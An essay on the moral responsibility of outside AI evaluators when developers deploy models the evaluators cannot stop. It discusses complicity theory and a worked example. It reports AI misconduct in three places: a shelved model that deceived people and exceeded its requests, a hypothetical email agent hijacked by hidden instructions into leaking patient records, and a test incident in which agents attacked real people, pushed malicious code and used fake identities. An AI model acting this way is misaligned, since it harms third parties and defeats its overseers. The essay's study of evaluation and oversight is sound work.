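# The moral responsibility of outside AI evaluators for deployments they cannot stop

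## What outside evaluators do and who decides on deployment

External evaluators are outside organizations that test AI models or review the safety claims of the companies that build them (developers). They need the developer's permission to do this work. The developer hears their findings, then decides by itself whether to deploy the model, which means putting it to use inside the company or making it available to the public. An evaluator that finds something alarming can tell the developer and sometimes the public, but ordinarily it cannot stop the deployment.

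Suppose the deployment then causes harm. The evaluator saw the model before almost anyone else outside the company. It may have recorded the danger that caused the harm, and it may have been named in the launch documents. People disagree about what the evaluator is responsible for in such a case, and some of the disagreement comes from vague ideas of what evaluators do and what power they have.

Four organizations show the range of outside evaluators. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that measures what AI agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, can do on a computer, from small code edits to unsupervised AI research. More recently it has studied whether agents might take actions that no human intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain them. Apollo Research began in 2023 with a narrower focus on deceptive alignment, in which a model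 appears to share its developer's aims while pursuing others. SecureBio tests whether models could help someone cause a biological disaster. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government, which set it up in 2023 to test advanced models, not to regulate them.

### From first access to published report

Outside evaluators usually have no right to see an unreleased model, so they must first negotiate access with its developer. In 2024 SecureBio wanted to test models for biological risk before release, and without a government mandate it had to arrange this with each developer separately. The two sides agree on which model the evaluator will see, for how long, and what it may tell outsiders. Contracts are more extensive for embedded evaluators, who work inside the developer with almost as much access as an employee.

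Evaluators' access to models varies widely. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, in early 2024, Google gave outside groups access to a February version of the model through a chat window and an API for some weeks, and let them turn its safety filters down or off. Some groups worked on it full time and others one to three days a week. This was black-box access, meaning the testers could see the model's inputs and outputs but not its internal workings. An evaluator with deeper access can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further to see what it could then do.

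Next, evaluators design a test for the risk that concerns them. To assess whether a model could help with a cyberattack, for example, they can score it on a set of break-in exercises on a sealed network. A poor result can mean either that the model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to draw it out. Staff therefore try to draw out the model's abilities, a process called elicitation, by giving it tools, trying different instructions and looking into failures. They also read the logs, since a model may pass a test by cheating or fail it because a tool was broken.

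It is easy to draw the wrong conclusions from test results about the product that customers will use. METR's staff, then part of the Alignment Research Center, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release in 2023. They had several early versions of the model but could not fine-tune any of them, and they never had the version that OpenAI launched, which could take in more text at once and solved some problems better. OpenAI acknowledged these limits in its system card, the safety document that a developer publishes with a model. It conceded that a reliable judgment of the launched model's risky abilities would require tests on the final version, with the evaluators doing their own fine-tuning. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, by METR's founder Barnes (2024), quotes the passage at length.

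The setting in which a model is deployed matters as well as its version. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) separates evaluations of a model from audits of its deployment, which examine who will get access and what the model will be able to reach, such as the internet or particular software. A model that is harmless in a chat window could do damage with a company's passwords. Apollo also lists audits of the plans for training a model, the security around it, and the institutions that govern it. An evaluator may have done sound work in one of these five areas and none in the others, and outsiders who learn only that it "tested the model" cannot tell which areas it covered.

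Finally, the evaluator writes up its findings. The developer commonly reads a draft first, to correct errors and keep out trade secrets or dangerous details, and its contract may allow it to remove information from the published version (a redaction right). The public then gets a few paragraphs in the developer's system card, a separate report by the evaluator, or nothing. METR now also conducts incident investigations after launch, examining something that has already gone wrong.

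### The developer decides

Once they have the findings, people at the developer decide whether to launch the model. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and planned to follow it in October with GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) says the new model was meant to be a major improvement, especially at handling tasks without human help. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company held the model back because it showed what the company regarded as high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked of it without checking back for directions.

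OpenAI gave up the launch because of evidence from its own internal tests. The case shows that a developer will sometimes hold back a nearly finished product to its own disadvantage. It is weak evidence about what happens when an outsider brings the same findings and the developer's staff interpret them differently. The announcement also concerned release to customers. Continuing to use such a model among the company's own staff is a separate deployment decision, which is much harder for outsiders to observe. Jain did say that OpenAI wants its development to be safe in both settings.

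An outside evaluator has no vote on deployment, partly because the developer owns the model and controls the computers that run it, while the evaluator has a login that the developer can cancel. The agreement between them grants access and does not normally cover the release decision. An evaluator could gain a vote if the developer promised by contract not to launch without that evaluator's approval, or if a legislature required the approval.

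Developers have little commercial reason to promise outside evaluators a veto over deployment. They also have some legitimate reasons to hold back, because the tests are immature and a mistaken veto would keep a useful product from people who want it. Evaluators may hesitate too, because people will hold an organization that can block deployments responsible for every deployment it allows.

### A veto and four weaker kinds of influence

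A veto is a recognized power to stop a deployment, so a developer that went ahead despite one would breach a contract or the law. An evaluator without a veto can still affect a deployment. For example, its findings might cause such an uproar that the developer postpones the launch, even though no rule prevents the developer from going ahead.

An evaluator without a veto still has ways to act if, for example, it discovers a week before launch that a model sometimes switches off the logging of its actions.

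An outside evaluator can give *advice* by telling the developer's safety staff what it saw and recommending a fix or a delay. This is often the most useful thing it can do, because the people who can repair the model learn of the fault while there is still time. But if they disagree, the advice has no further effect, and nobody outside the company need ever know about it.

*Publication* lets people outside the developer act on an evaluator's findings. Customers may decide to wait, and regulators may start asking questions. The evaluator must be free to publish early enough to affect the deployment, because a report that appears a month after launch can inform only the next decision. The developer also chooses which evaluators to invite back, so an evaluator that publishes candid findings may not be invited again.

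*Refusal to sign* means withholding a conclusion that the developer wants to show someone, such as a statement that its logging works. A refusal's effect depends almost entirely on who requires the signature. If an insurer will not cover the product without it, refusal comes close to a veto. If nobody requires it, the developer can launch anyway or look for a more willing evaluator.

The last possibility is *withdrawal*, in which the evaluator stops work and asks the developer not to use its name. It then has no part in what follows, but it also loses the access it might have used to catch the next fault, and if it leaves quietly, the public learns nothing.

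These kinds of influence depend on one another. A developer has more reason to listen to an evaluator's advice when it knows the evaluator may publish. In practice, an evaluator that has promised complete secrecy can only advise privately or leave quietly.

### How evaluators describe their own role

METR was in roughly that position in its early work. On 30 May 2024 Barnes posted a public clarification because people had become unsure whether METR was an auditor. Barnes wrote that METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anything, or that it provided meaningful oversight or accountability. Its work on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude had consisted of informal pilots and research collaborations, all under non-disclosure agreements. METR had no right or responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and, in Barnes's words, "there wasn't any formal expectation it would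 inform deployment decisions". It had also lacked the access that a proper evaluation needs.

METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023, and seems to have had no special access to unreleased models in the year after that. It wanted to dispel the mistaken belief that it had official oversight relationships with all the leading developers and would speak up if it saw something really worrying.

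That statement is out of date, and METR's role has since grown. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and it publishes its own assessments. It partners with the UK AI Security Institute, which also helps fund it, and advises the European AI Office under a paid contract. METR accepts no money from AI companies, but it does accept a significant amount of free use of their models. Its policy is to disclose in its reports any conflict of interest it cannot remove.

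Publication is the difference from 2024 that matters most for responsibility, because an evaluator that can publish can no longer say that secrecy left it nothing to do. But METR still describes its purpose as providing evidence so that the public, governments and companies can make informed decisions, and it does not present itself as the body that makes those decisions.

In 2023 Apollo Research described itself as an external auditor and argued that outsiders have an advantage over a company's own reviewers, who may go easy on a model to avoid seeming to slow down their colleagues. In the same document it warned that audits can produce false confidence or serve as safety-washing, the use of apparent safety work to make a product or company seem safer than the evidence shows. Apollo Research also wrote that deployment audits should prevent deployments that are too risky, and that auditors'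 recommendations need regulatory authority behind them if they are to improve safety. Without that authority, an auditor can prevent a deployment only if the developer agrees.

### What the White House Accord asks of six companies

American policy has since given external auditors a more prominent place, though so far without that backing. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" being the administration's term for AI). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

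1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well they are aligned, during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and they should keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls operate as intended and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
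4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company deals with the problems.

The auditor cannot stop a deployment and can only report to the board committee, which decides how to act. The audit also covers the company's controls rather than the release decision itself, so a company could have controls in perfect order and still launch a model that those controls had flagged. A committee might halt a launch because of a bad report, which would be a real gain, but the decision would still be the company's, made on an outsider's advice.

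The agreement also states no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that he also praised the companies' "self-policing". The signatories left open the possibility of turning the four steps into law over time. One bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would license independent verification organizations to judge companies' safety frameworks (Fortune, 2026).

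The September text set no deadlines, but officials and the six companies agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December. The White House statement appears in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

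The companies have to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, which is odd because an audit is a check against a stated standard. The auditors might help write the standards, but then they would be judging controls they had helped design. They might instead start with a narrower review. Either way, a company could truthfully announce in early January that it has an external safety auditor before that auditor has reached any conclusions.

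### Blame and false reassurance

A customer who read such an announcement might well feel reassured, and the auditor would have done nothing wrong. Two questions therefore need separate answers. The first, the question of complicity, is whether the evaluator knowingly or culpably contributed to the harm in a way that makes it share responsibility for what the developer did. The second is whether the evaluator's presence misleads customers, officials or the developer's own directors into thinking a deployment is safer than the evidence shows.

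An evaluator can be at fault without misleading the public. For example, it might test a model carelessly under a non-disclosure agreement, miss an obvious danger and tell the developer that the model is safe. The test could not have reassured customers, who didn't know about it, but the developer relied on the result, so the evaluator may bear part of the blame for any resulting harm.

Before May 2024, people credited METR with an oversight role that, by its own account, it had never meant to claim. An evaluator in that position may be blameless until it learns of the mistake. If it then chooses to stay silent, others can fairly hold it responsible for the reassurance people continue to take from its name.

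## How to judge whether an evaluator shares the blame

An evaluator that lets people misread its role has itself done something wrong. Whether it also shares the blame for the deployment is a question of complicity, which philosophers and criminal lawyers have long debated.

In *On complicity and compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2017) define complicity as contributing to someone else's wrongdoing. They distinguish accomplices from co-principals, who carry out a wrong together and each bear full responsibility for it. They exclude people whose involvement had no causal effect, such as someone who pardons a wrong that is already over. An evaluator that plans with a developer to hide a danger from regulators is therefore a co-principal in the concealment. An evaluator that had no dealings with a model until after its launch is not complicit in the launch, whatever it later says about the model.

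Someone judging an evaluator can work through six questions in order:

1. Was the deployment wrong?
2. Did the evaluator contribute to it?
3. What did the evaluator know, and what should it have known?
4. How free was it to act differently?
5. Did it share the developer's aim?
6. What did its role oblige it to do?

If the deployment was not wrong, or the evaluator contributed nothing to it, the evaluator is not complicit. Ignorance or coercion can excuse an evaluator that did contribute. The developer's aim and the evaluator's role mostly affect how much blame remains, although the role also matters when the evaluator is accused of failing to act.

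### Was the deployment wrong?

Anyone judging whether a deployment was wrongful should look at what people at the developer knew, or could have found out, on the day they decided. Harm alone doesn't show that the deployment was wrongful, because a developer may have tested the model thoroughly, fixed the problems it found, warned its customers and still been unlucky. A developer can also act wrongly and, by luck, cause no harm. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025), in *Ethical risk for AI*, point out that reckless driving can be a wrong even if the driver hits nobody.

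It also helps to specify which wrong is being judged, because the same evaluator may be blameless for the launch of a model with a known weakness but complicit in a false statement to customers that outside tests found nothing serious. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online summary of their theory, gives a similar example in which a person who helps plan a robbery and then backs out is a co-principal in the conspiracy but only a contributor to the robbery.

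An accomplice can be more to blame than the person who commits the wrong. In extracts from *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin discuss a man who kills a woman because someone has threatened to kill his wife if he refuses. The killing is a worse act than the threat, but the person who made the threat is more to blame because the killer acted under duress. They conclude that an accomplice's blame depends on how bad the wrong was, not on how blameworthy the wrongdoer was. So if a developer's directors launched a dangerous model in good faith because an evaluator had misled them, their good faith does not excuse the evaluator.

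### Did the evaluator contribute to it?

The main theories of complicity disagree most about contribution. In *Complicity and Causality* (2007), the legal philosopher John Gardner argues that it has to be causal. Wrongdoers and their accomplices both change what happens in the world, and accomplices do it by affecting what the wrongdoer does. Someone who pays a hitman causes a death, but the hitman is the killer and the client is an accomplice. On this view, help or encouragement counts only if it actually helps or encourages the wrongdoer. A failed attempt to help may be wrong, but it is not complicity.

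Someone applying Gardner's account would ask whether the evaluator's work contributed to the launch. For example, the directors may have read the evaluator's report before approving the model, or a large customer may have required an outside test before buying. If nobody opened the report, the evaluator did not contribute to the launch, however careless its work was.

Gardner also thinks that failing to prevent a wrong can make someone an accomplice. People are usually much better placed to control their own conduct than to police other people's, which keeps this view from making everyone an accomplice to everything. But this limit applies less to evaluators than to most outsiders, because a week before a launch, an evaluator may be the only organization outside the developer that knows about a fault.

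Christopher Kutz, a philosopher of law, started from harms that large groups cause together, where no member's part seems to matter. One of his cases is the bombing of Dresden, in which a single airman could truthfully say he had no effect on the number of dead. According to *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, a short online discussion of his book, Kutz thinks the airman still has a deep and permanent moral connection to the firestorm, which someone at home in Iowa did not have. *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (Pauer-Studer, 2018) quotes the principle Kutz drew from such cases, which begins, "I am accountable for what others do when I intentionally participate". Under this principle, people are accountable regardless of how much difference they made.

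Whether an evaluator shares the blame then depends on what it participates in. Kutz discusses Miriam, a researcher with pacifist leanings who works in a university laboratory on technology that the US Defense Department funds and will probably use in weapons. She says she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work there makes sense only as part of the larger project, so she cannot disown its goal. An evaluator might similarly say that it only runs the tests.

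But testing, unlike Miriam's research, often makes sense apart from the launch. An evaluator that publishes its results whether or not the developer likes them is informing the public, and it would have the same reason to do the work if the developer cancelled the product. Kutz's reasoning fits much better when the developer has already fixed the launch date, the report is confidential, and the only use for the work is a sentence in the launch announcement, because the evaluator's work is then a step in the launch.

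Kutz has applied his view to the US government lawyers who wrote memoranda defending abusive interrogations after 2001. Officials might well have ordered the abuse anyway, but Kutz holds the lawyers responsible because they encouraged the policy and gave cover to the people who carried it out. This is probably the closest case in the literature to an evaluator whose report a developer uses as cover. An important difference is that the lawyers argued for one side, while an evaluator that reports candidly does not.

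Defenders of a causal requirement think Kutz gives up too much. *Co-responsibility and Causal Involvement* (2013) argues that when we hold someone to account for an event, we assume that what she did helps explain why it happened. Without that assumption, it is hard to see what assigning responsibility is for.

Lepora and Goodin take a position between the two. They require a contribution that is causal or *potentially* causal, and they say it can vary in degree. A contribution counts for more if it is essential rather than minor, and if it is closer to the wrong. A report that directors read on the morning of their vote, for example, is closer to the launch than a test method that the evaluator published a year earlier. It also matters whether the contributor could still have reversed what it did. An evaluator can usually withdraw permission to use its name until the announcement goes out.

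The most workable threshold is potential contribution, meaning that an evaluator can share the blame if its work could have contributed to the deployment, even if nobody can prove that it did. Outsiders can rarely find out what persuaded a developer's directors, so if blame required proof of an actual effect, an evaluator could escape it just because the minutes were secret. How much the contribution counts can then depend on how strong the evidence is that it had an effect.

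### What did the evaluator know, and what should it have known?

To be complicit, an evaluator must know that its work could contribute to the deployment and that the deployment would be wrong. Lepora and Goodin also count what it "could and should have known". This excludes facts that the evaluator had no possible way to discover, since nobody can say it should have discovered them.

What an evaluator could have known matters a great deal when a developer limits access. METR never had the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI launched, so it could not have known about a fault that existed only in that version. But it did know that it lacked the final version. An evaluator in that position should limit its conclusions to what its access allowed it to test. If it calls the launched product safe, it cannot later plead ignorance, because it knew it had not tested that version.

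An evaluator's ignorance can also result from its own choices. Suppose an evaluator agrees to skip any test involving outside email because the developer says that this part of the product is unfinished. The evaluator may then not know that hidden instructions in an email can take over the model. Any fault lies in that agreement. Anyone assessing blame should ask whether a competent evaluator would have accepted the exclusion and whether readers of the report could tell that those tests were excluded.

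Not wanting to help does not excuse an evaluator that knows about the danger. Lepora and Goodin hold that contributing knowingly is enough for complicity, even if the contributor never acted jointly with the wrongdoer. Kutz's principle is narrower because it requires intentional participation, but Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, argues for widening it to include knowing participation.

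### How free was the evaluator to act differently?

*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* classes bank tellers who open a vault at gunpoint as complicit in the robbery but not blameworthy, because they did not act voluntarily. Evaluators are almost never coerced to that degree. They usually risk losing access, money or goodwill, and these pressures can reduce blame without removing it. A small nonprofit that would have to close if its main client left is under more pressure than a large firm with fifty clients.

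An evaluator's freedom has to be judged separately for each action it might have taken. An evaluator without a veto was not free to stop the launch, so nobody should blame it for failing to do so. But it may still have been free to warn the safety staff, refuse to sign a conclusion or ask the developer to remove its name, and the lack of a veto does not excuse it for failing to take any of these steps that were open to it.

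A non-disclosure agreement does constrain what an evaluator may do in the week before a launch. But the evaluator usually signed it voluntarily, when it could foresee finding something serious, so it has to justify having signed. It may have a good reason, for instance that no developer would have given access on other terms and that private warnings had led to repairs before.

In *On Complicity and Compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2013) drew on experience of emergency medicine in conflict zones, where aid workers may have to supply a warlord to feed the starving. They think that contributing to a wrong can be right if nothing else would achieve some greater good. In their view the contribution is still a wrong, and people should acknowledge that instead of pointing to their pure intentions. An evaluator that accepts secrecy to get faults repaired could defend the bargain on these grounds,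 but it would need to check from time to time that the developer was repairing them.

### Did the evaluator share the developer's aim?

Nearly every evaluator shares some aims with the developer. Both may want the product to work and to be safe. The aim that matters for blame is the wrongful one, such as getting a model past the directors before they learn how serious a fault is. An evaluator that wants the developer's business next year has a conflict of interest, but it does not share the wrongful aim until it starts helping to achieve it.

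An evaluator can be complicit without sharing the wrongdoer's aim, but sharing it makes the complicity worse. Lepora and Goodin think accomplices who approve of the wrong are worse than those who merely know about it. Investigators may find evidence of approval in correspondence. An email in which an evaluator suggests wording that "won't alarm the board" is far more damaging than one in which it accepts the same wording under protest.

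### What did the evaluator's role oblige it to do?

When people rely on an evaluator to report unsafe models, the evaluator's silence can contribute to the harm. A stranger who hears a rumor about such a model can usually ignore it, but the evaluator cannot. A night guard who deliberately leaves the alarm off helps the burglars by doing nothing. Douglas and colleagues separate *role responsibility*, the functions that go with a position, from *blameworthiness*, which depends on what someone did in that position, so a guard is not guilty of a burglary just for having the job.

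An evaluator and its critics may disagree about what the evaluator's role was. We can judge such disagreements as Pauer-Studer does, by asking whether a person's description of her job is coherent given the rules and purposes of the practice she takes part in. A basketball player who commits a foul is still playing basketball, but someone who rejects the game's basic rules is not. Pauer-Studer proposes this test in place of Kutz's claim that Miriam cannot sincerely disown the weapons project. She objects that his claim relies too much on psychology, because some people can deceive themselves without any strain.

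An organization can't coherently call itself an independent evaluator while letting its client decide what it concludes. An organization that calls its work a private research collaboration, as METR later described its early tests, has promised the public less. Similarly, courts have had to decide which outsiders may sue financial auditors over an audit they relied on.

### Lepora and Goodin's formula

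The six questions produce a list of considerations, and people may want to know how to combine them. In the extracts from their book, Lepora and Goodin make blame a function of four factors: how bad the wrong was, how responsible the accomplice was for contributing, how much it contributed and how far it shared the wrongdoer's purpose. The arithmetic appears in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*:

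**CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)**

CB is the blame for complicity. RF, the responsibility factor, combines voluntariness with the two kinds of knowledge. BF is the badness of the wrong, CF is the contribution, and SP is the shared purpose. Because RF appears in both halves of the formula, an accomplice with no responsibility, such as the bank teller, scores zero. An accomplice with no shared purpose can still score high from the first half alone.

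The formula would give a positive score to someone who shares the wrongdoer's purpose but contributes nothing, even though Lepora and Goodin say that such a person is not complicit. It is therefore safer to establish a contribution before applying the formula. The second half of the formula also leaves out badness, so sharing the purpose of a massacre adds no more blame than sharing the purpose of a petty fraud, unless the person scoring accounts for the difference in SP.

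The formula also has no separate factor for role, so an evaluator's role can matter only by affecting what it should have known and whether its silence counts as a contribution. The formula is most useful for getting people to state which factor they disagree about.

### The problem of many hands

Many people contribute to a deployment. Engineers build the model, several evaluators test parts of it, a safety team writes a summary, and directors approve the launch. Each can blame someone else. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this *the problem of many hands*. He was writing about government, where so many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard to say who is responsible for it.

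Kutz warns that if individuals answer only for the effects they produce, and no individual makes a difference, then "no one is accountable for what we do together" (quoted in Soyo_Kim, 2025, *Kutz (2000) Complicity (4) Moral Accountability and Collective Action*).

Thompson argued for judging officials by what each personally did and knew. He rejected putting all the blame on the person at the top, who may have known little about what subordinates did. He also rejected blaming only the organization as a whole, because that lets every individual in it escape blame. For an AI deployment, his approach means going through the six questions separately for each evaluator and for particular people at the developer.

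Blame is not a fixed amount that these people divide among themselves, so if two evaluators hide the same danger, neither one's guilt is halved because of the other. Collins and de Haan, in *Interconnected Blameworthiness*, separate the *scope* of a person's blame, meaning how much of what the group did she answers for, from its *degree*. They argue that the scope grows when members share intentions, influence one another and know what the others are doing. Two evaluators that agree to keep quiet therefore answer for more than two that make the same choice without knowing about each other.

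Blame is harder to judge when each evaluator assumes that another has tested for a risk. Suppose one organization tests a model for biological risk and another tests it for cyberattacks, and each assumes someone else has checked what the model does with private data. Neither has failed at its own task. The developer is mainly at fault, since it alone knew who was testing what. An evaluator can protect itself and its readers by listing the important things it did not test.

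### "The developer would have deployed it anyway"

An evaluator accused of complicity will often reply that the developer would have launched the model anyway. This may well be true, because the evaluator had no veto.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) examined the reply "if I don't do it, someone else will" in his essay *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He noted that it is one of many arguments that appeal to how little a single act matters. Glover judged acts by their consequences, and he accepted that an act that makes no difference is not wrong. But he thought people were much too quick to believe that their own acts made no difference.

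One mistake is what Glover called a *size illusion*. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes on Glover's essay, illustrates it with a donation to famine relief. The donor wrongly concludes that because the donation will not end the famine, it will make no significant difference to anyone, when it might save one person. Similarly, an evaluator's public warning may not stop a launch, but a hospital that reads it may keep the model away from patient records.

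Glover also thought that tiny effects add up. In his example, a hundred villagers each have a lunch of a hundred beans, and a hundred bandits each take one bean from every plate. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, but together the bandits leave the village with nothing to eat, and Glover held each of them responsible for the equivalent of one lunch. Customers' trust in a model may build up in the same way, from many small endorsements, none of which would persuade anyone on its own.

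Some effects also reinforce themselves, and Glover called these *spirals*. For example, a political party that loses votes looks unlikely to win, so it loses more. Similarly, each evaluator that accepts a ban on publishing makes it easier for developers to demand the same ban from the next one. The harm from accepting a ban may therefore be much larger than the harm visible in a single launch.

The defence is more plausible when two causes occur together and either would have been enough. Suppose two evaluators each send a clean report, and the directors would have approved the launch on the basis of either one. Then neither report made a difference. Parfit (1984), in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, held that an act can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. In one of his examples, two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet would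 have been fatal.

Parfit later changed his mind. In *What We Together Do*, a rough draft, Parfit (1988) says that the mistake was his own and that "we never need to appeal to these effects". His earlier argument is therefore weak support for blaming both evaluators. A stronger reason to blame both is that neither knew about the other's report, so each took a real risk of tipping the decision. Gardner thinks this risk helps to justify a general rule against assisting wrongdoers, even when the help turns out to be unnecessary.

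Gardner also discusses an arms dealer who justifies his sales by saying that a competitor would have sold the same weapons. According to Gardner, the dealer can use this justification only if he sold weapons *in order to* prevent the competitor's sales, and he plainly did it for the money. An evaluator that says a less careful firm would have taken its place should meet the same condition. If it took the work to keep that firm out, its records from the time should show this, and it should in fact have been more careful.

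Bernard Williams doubted that calculations of this kind settle what a person should do. In a 1973 critique of utilitarianism, he imagined George, an unemployed chemist who objects to chemical and biological weapons. George is offered a job in a weapons laboratory, and a more zealous chemist will take it if he refuses. If only the consequences count, George should accept. Williams thought this reasoning ignored George's integrity, because George's convictions are part of who he is and he is specially responsible for what he himself does, as opposed to what others do if he refuses.

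Williams accepted that people may sometimes have to do harm to prevent greater harm. In his companion case, a captain will shoot twenty villagers unless a visitor named Jim shoots one of them. Williams thought that Jim probably should shoot, though he objected to how easily utilitarians reached that answer. Gardner describes the view of some critics who go further and think it is just squeamish to give one's own wrongs more weight than other people's. An evaluator that stopped testing a dangerous model mainly to protect its own reputation would be open to that criticism, especially if nobody took over the testing.

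Integrity gives an evaluator a stronger reason to refuse to sign a false conclusion than to refuse to test at all. Nobody can get useful information from an evaluator that will sign what it does not believe, so signing even one such conclusion damages its other work too.

The defence that the launch would have happened anyway therefore works best against the charge that an evaluator should have prevented it. An evaluator that warned the right people, had no power to do more and contributed nothing else is not to blame for failing to stop the developer. The defence does not excuse a false or misleading statement, because the evaluator made that statement itself, and the people who relied on it might have acted differently even though the developer would not. An evaluator that uses this defence also needs evidence that the developer would have ignored bad news. It cannot simply assume this,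 because OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned launch.

### One weakness and three evaluators

Suppose an evaluator tests an AI agent that will read and answer email for medical clinics. In 12 of 50 trials, hidden instructions in an incoming message make the agent send patient records to a stranger. The evaluator tells the developer's safety staff the same day. The staff add a filter, which no outsider tests, and the developer launches the agent two weeks later without warning its customers. A month after the launch, a thief uses the weakness to steal records from a clinic.

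Now compare three ways in which the evaluator might have behaved in those two weeks:

- *It publishes.* A week before the launch, it posts a warning that leaves out the details a thief would need.
- *It stays silent.* Its contract forbids it to reveal findings. It sees a draft announcement that truthfully names it as a tester of the agent, and it does not object.
- *It softens its report.* At the developer's request, it replaces "12 of 50 trials" with "occasional errors on unusual messages". The directors read this version before they approve the launch.

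The deployment was wrong in all three versions. The developer's staff knew about a serious weakness, nobody outside had checked the repair, and the developer launched the agent without warning the clinics.

The evaluator that publishes a warning has contributed nothing to the launch. If anything, it worked against the launch, because clinics that read the warning could refuse to connect the agent to patient records. If the warning helped the thief, the evaluator would be contributing to the theft, which is a separate wrong. The evaluator was therefore right to leave out the details.

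The silent evaluator contributed through the customers, not through the directors, who had the full finding. A clinic that saw the evaluator's name in the announcement may have concluded that an independent expert was satisfied. Under Gardner's account, a judge would look for a clinic that actually relied on the name. Kutz would ask whether the evaluator intentionally took part in the launch, and its acceptance of the draft is some evidence that it did. Lepora and Goodin require only a potential contribution, which is easy to show here.

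The contract limited the silent evaluator's freedom, but the evaluator could have asked the developer to remove its name without revealing anything. A judge can fault it for not asking without deciding whether it should also have broken the contract, which is a question about whistleblowing.

The evaluator that softened its report contributed to the decision itself. It knew the true figure and knew that the directors would read the new wording, but it gave in for fear of losing a client. It helped the developer's staff keep the directors from learning how bad the weakness was, so it shared that part of the wrongful aim, though it did not want anyone to steal patient records. It also failed in its most basic duty, to tell its readers what it had found.

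The illustrative scores below show how the formula works. Badness and shared purpose are scored from 0 to 10, and responsibility and contribution from 0 to 1.

| Factor | Publishes | Stays silent | Softens its report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badness (BF) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Responsibility (RF) | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Contribution (CF) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Shared purpose (SP) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Blame for complicity (CB) | 0 | 1.6 | 6.3 |

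For the softened report, the calculation is (0.9 × 10 × 0.6) + (0.9 × 1) = 6.3. The result depends heavily on the contribution score (CF). If the evaluator had done exactly the same thing but the directors had barely glanced at the report, CF might fall to 0.1 and the total to 1.8, almost the same as for silence.

Most people would still rightly think much worse of the evaluator that softened its report. Gardner treats deceit as a wrong that a person commits directly. The evaluator was an accomplice in the launch, but it deceived the directors itself, so its blame for the deception does not depend on what the developer did next. The formula omits that blame because it measures only complicity in the launch.

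If the directors had known the true figure, they might have delayed the launch by a week or warned the clinics. The evaluator denied them that chance, even if, as it could argue in its defence, they would have approved the agent anyway.

### When an evaluator causes harm itself

Complicity requires another wrongdoer, but evaluators can also do harm themselves during a test, before the developer has deployed anything. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) came close to doing so in July 2026.

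AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test of seven models on two simulated networks, in which AI agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge. AISI gave the agents access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the most the models could do. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

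In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code, but a human reviewer refused. AISI investigated and found no resulting harm in the outside world, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

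AISI ran the agents and chose the conditions, and no developer's decision to deploy came between its test and the people the agents targeted. Its connection to these events therefore doesn't depend on a theory of complicity. On the usual view that software cannot bear moral blame, there was no other wrongdoer for AISI to assist. Whether AISI is to blame depends on whether it took reasonable care.

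Some of the facts count against AISI. The agents were active from 25 to 28 July, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it happened. Its general security monitoring detected the problem only when data left through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. A mistake in some of the instructions also led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. AISI says it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as the models improved.

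Other facts count in AISI's favor. Such settings were common practice among evaluators, and AISI had not anticipated attacks on real people. It ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, told the affected parties and published an account of its errors. These steps limited the damage and will help other evaluators, but they came after outsiders had been exposed to risk, so they can only slightly reduce the blame for the original lapse.

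AISI could disable the filters in this test because the developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, trusted it as a testing partner. If AISI was careless to run the test that way, the developers may have contributed to its wrong, the reverse of the usual case. Their share of the blame would depend on what they knew about the open internet connection and the lack of live monitoring.

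## Whether taking part makes an unsafe deployment look safe

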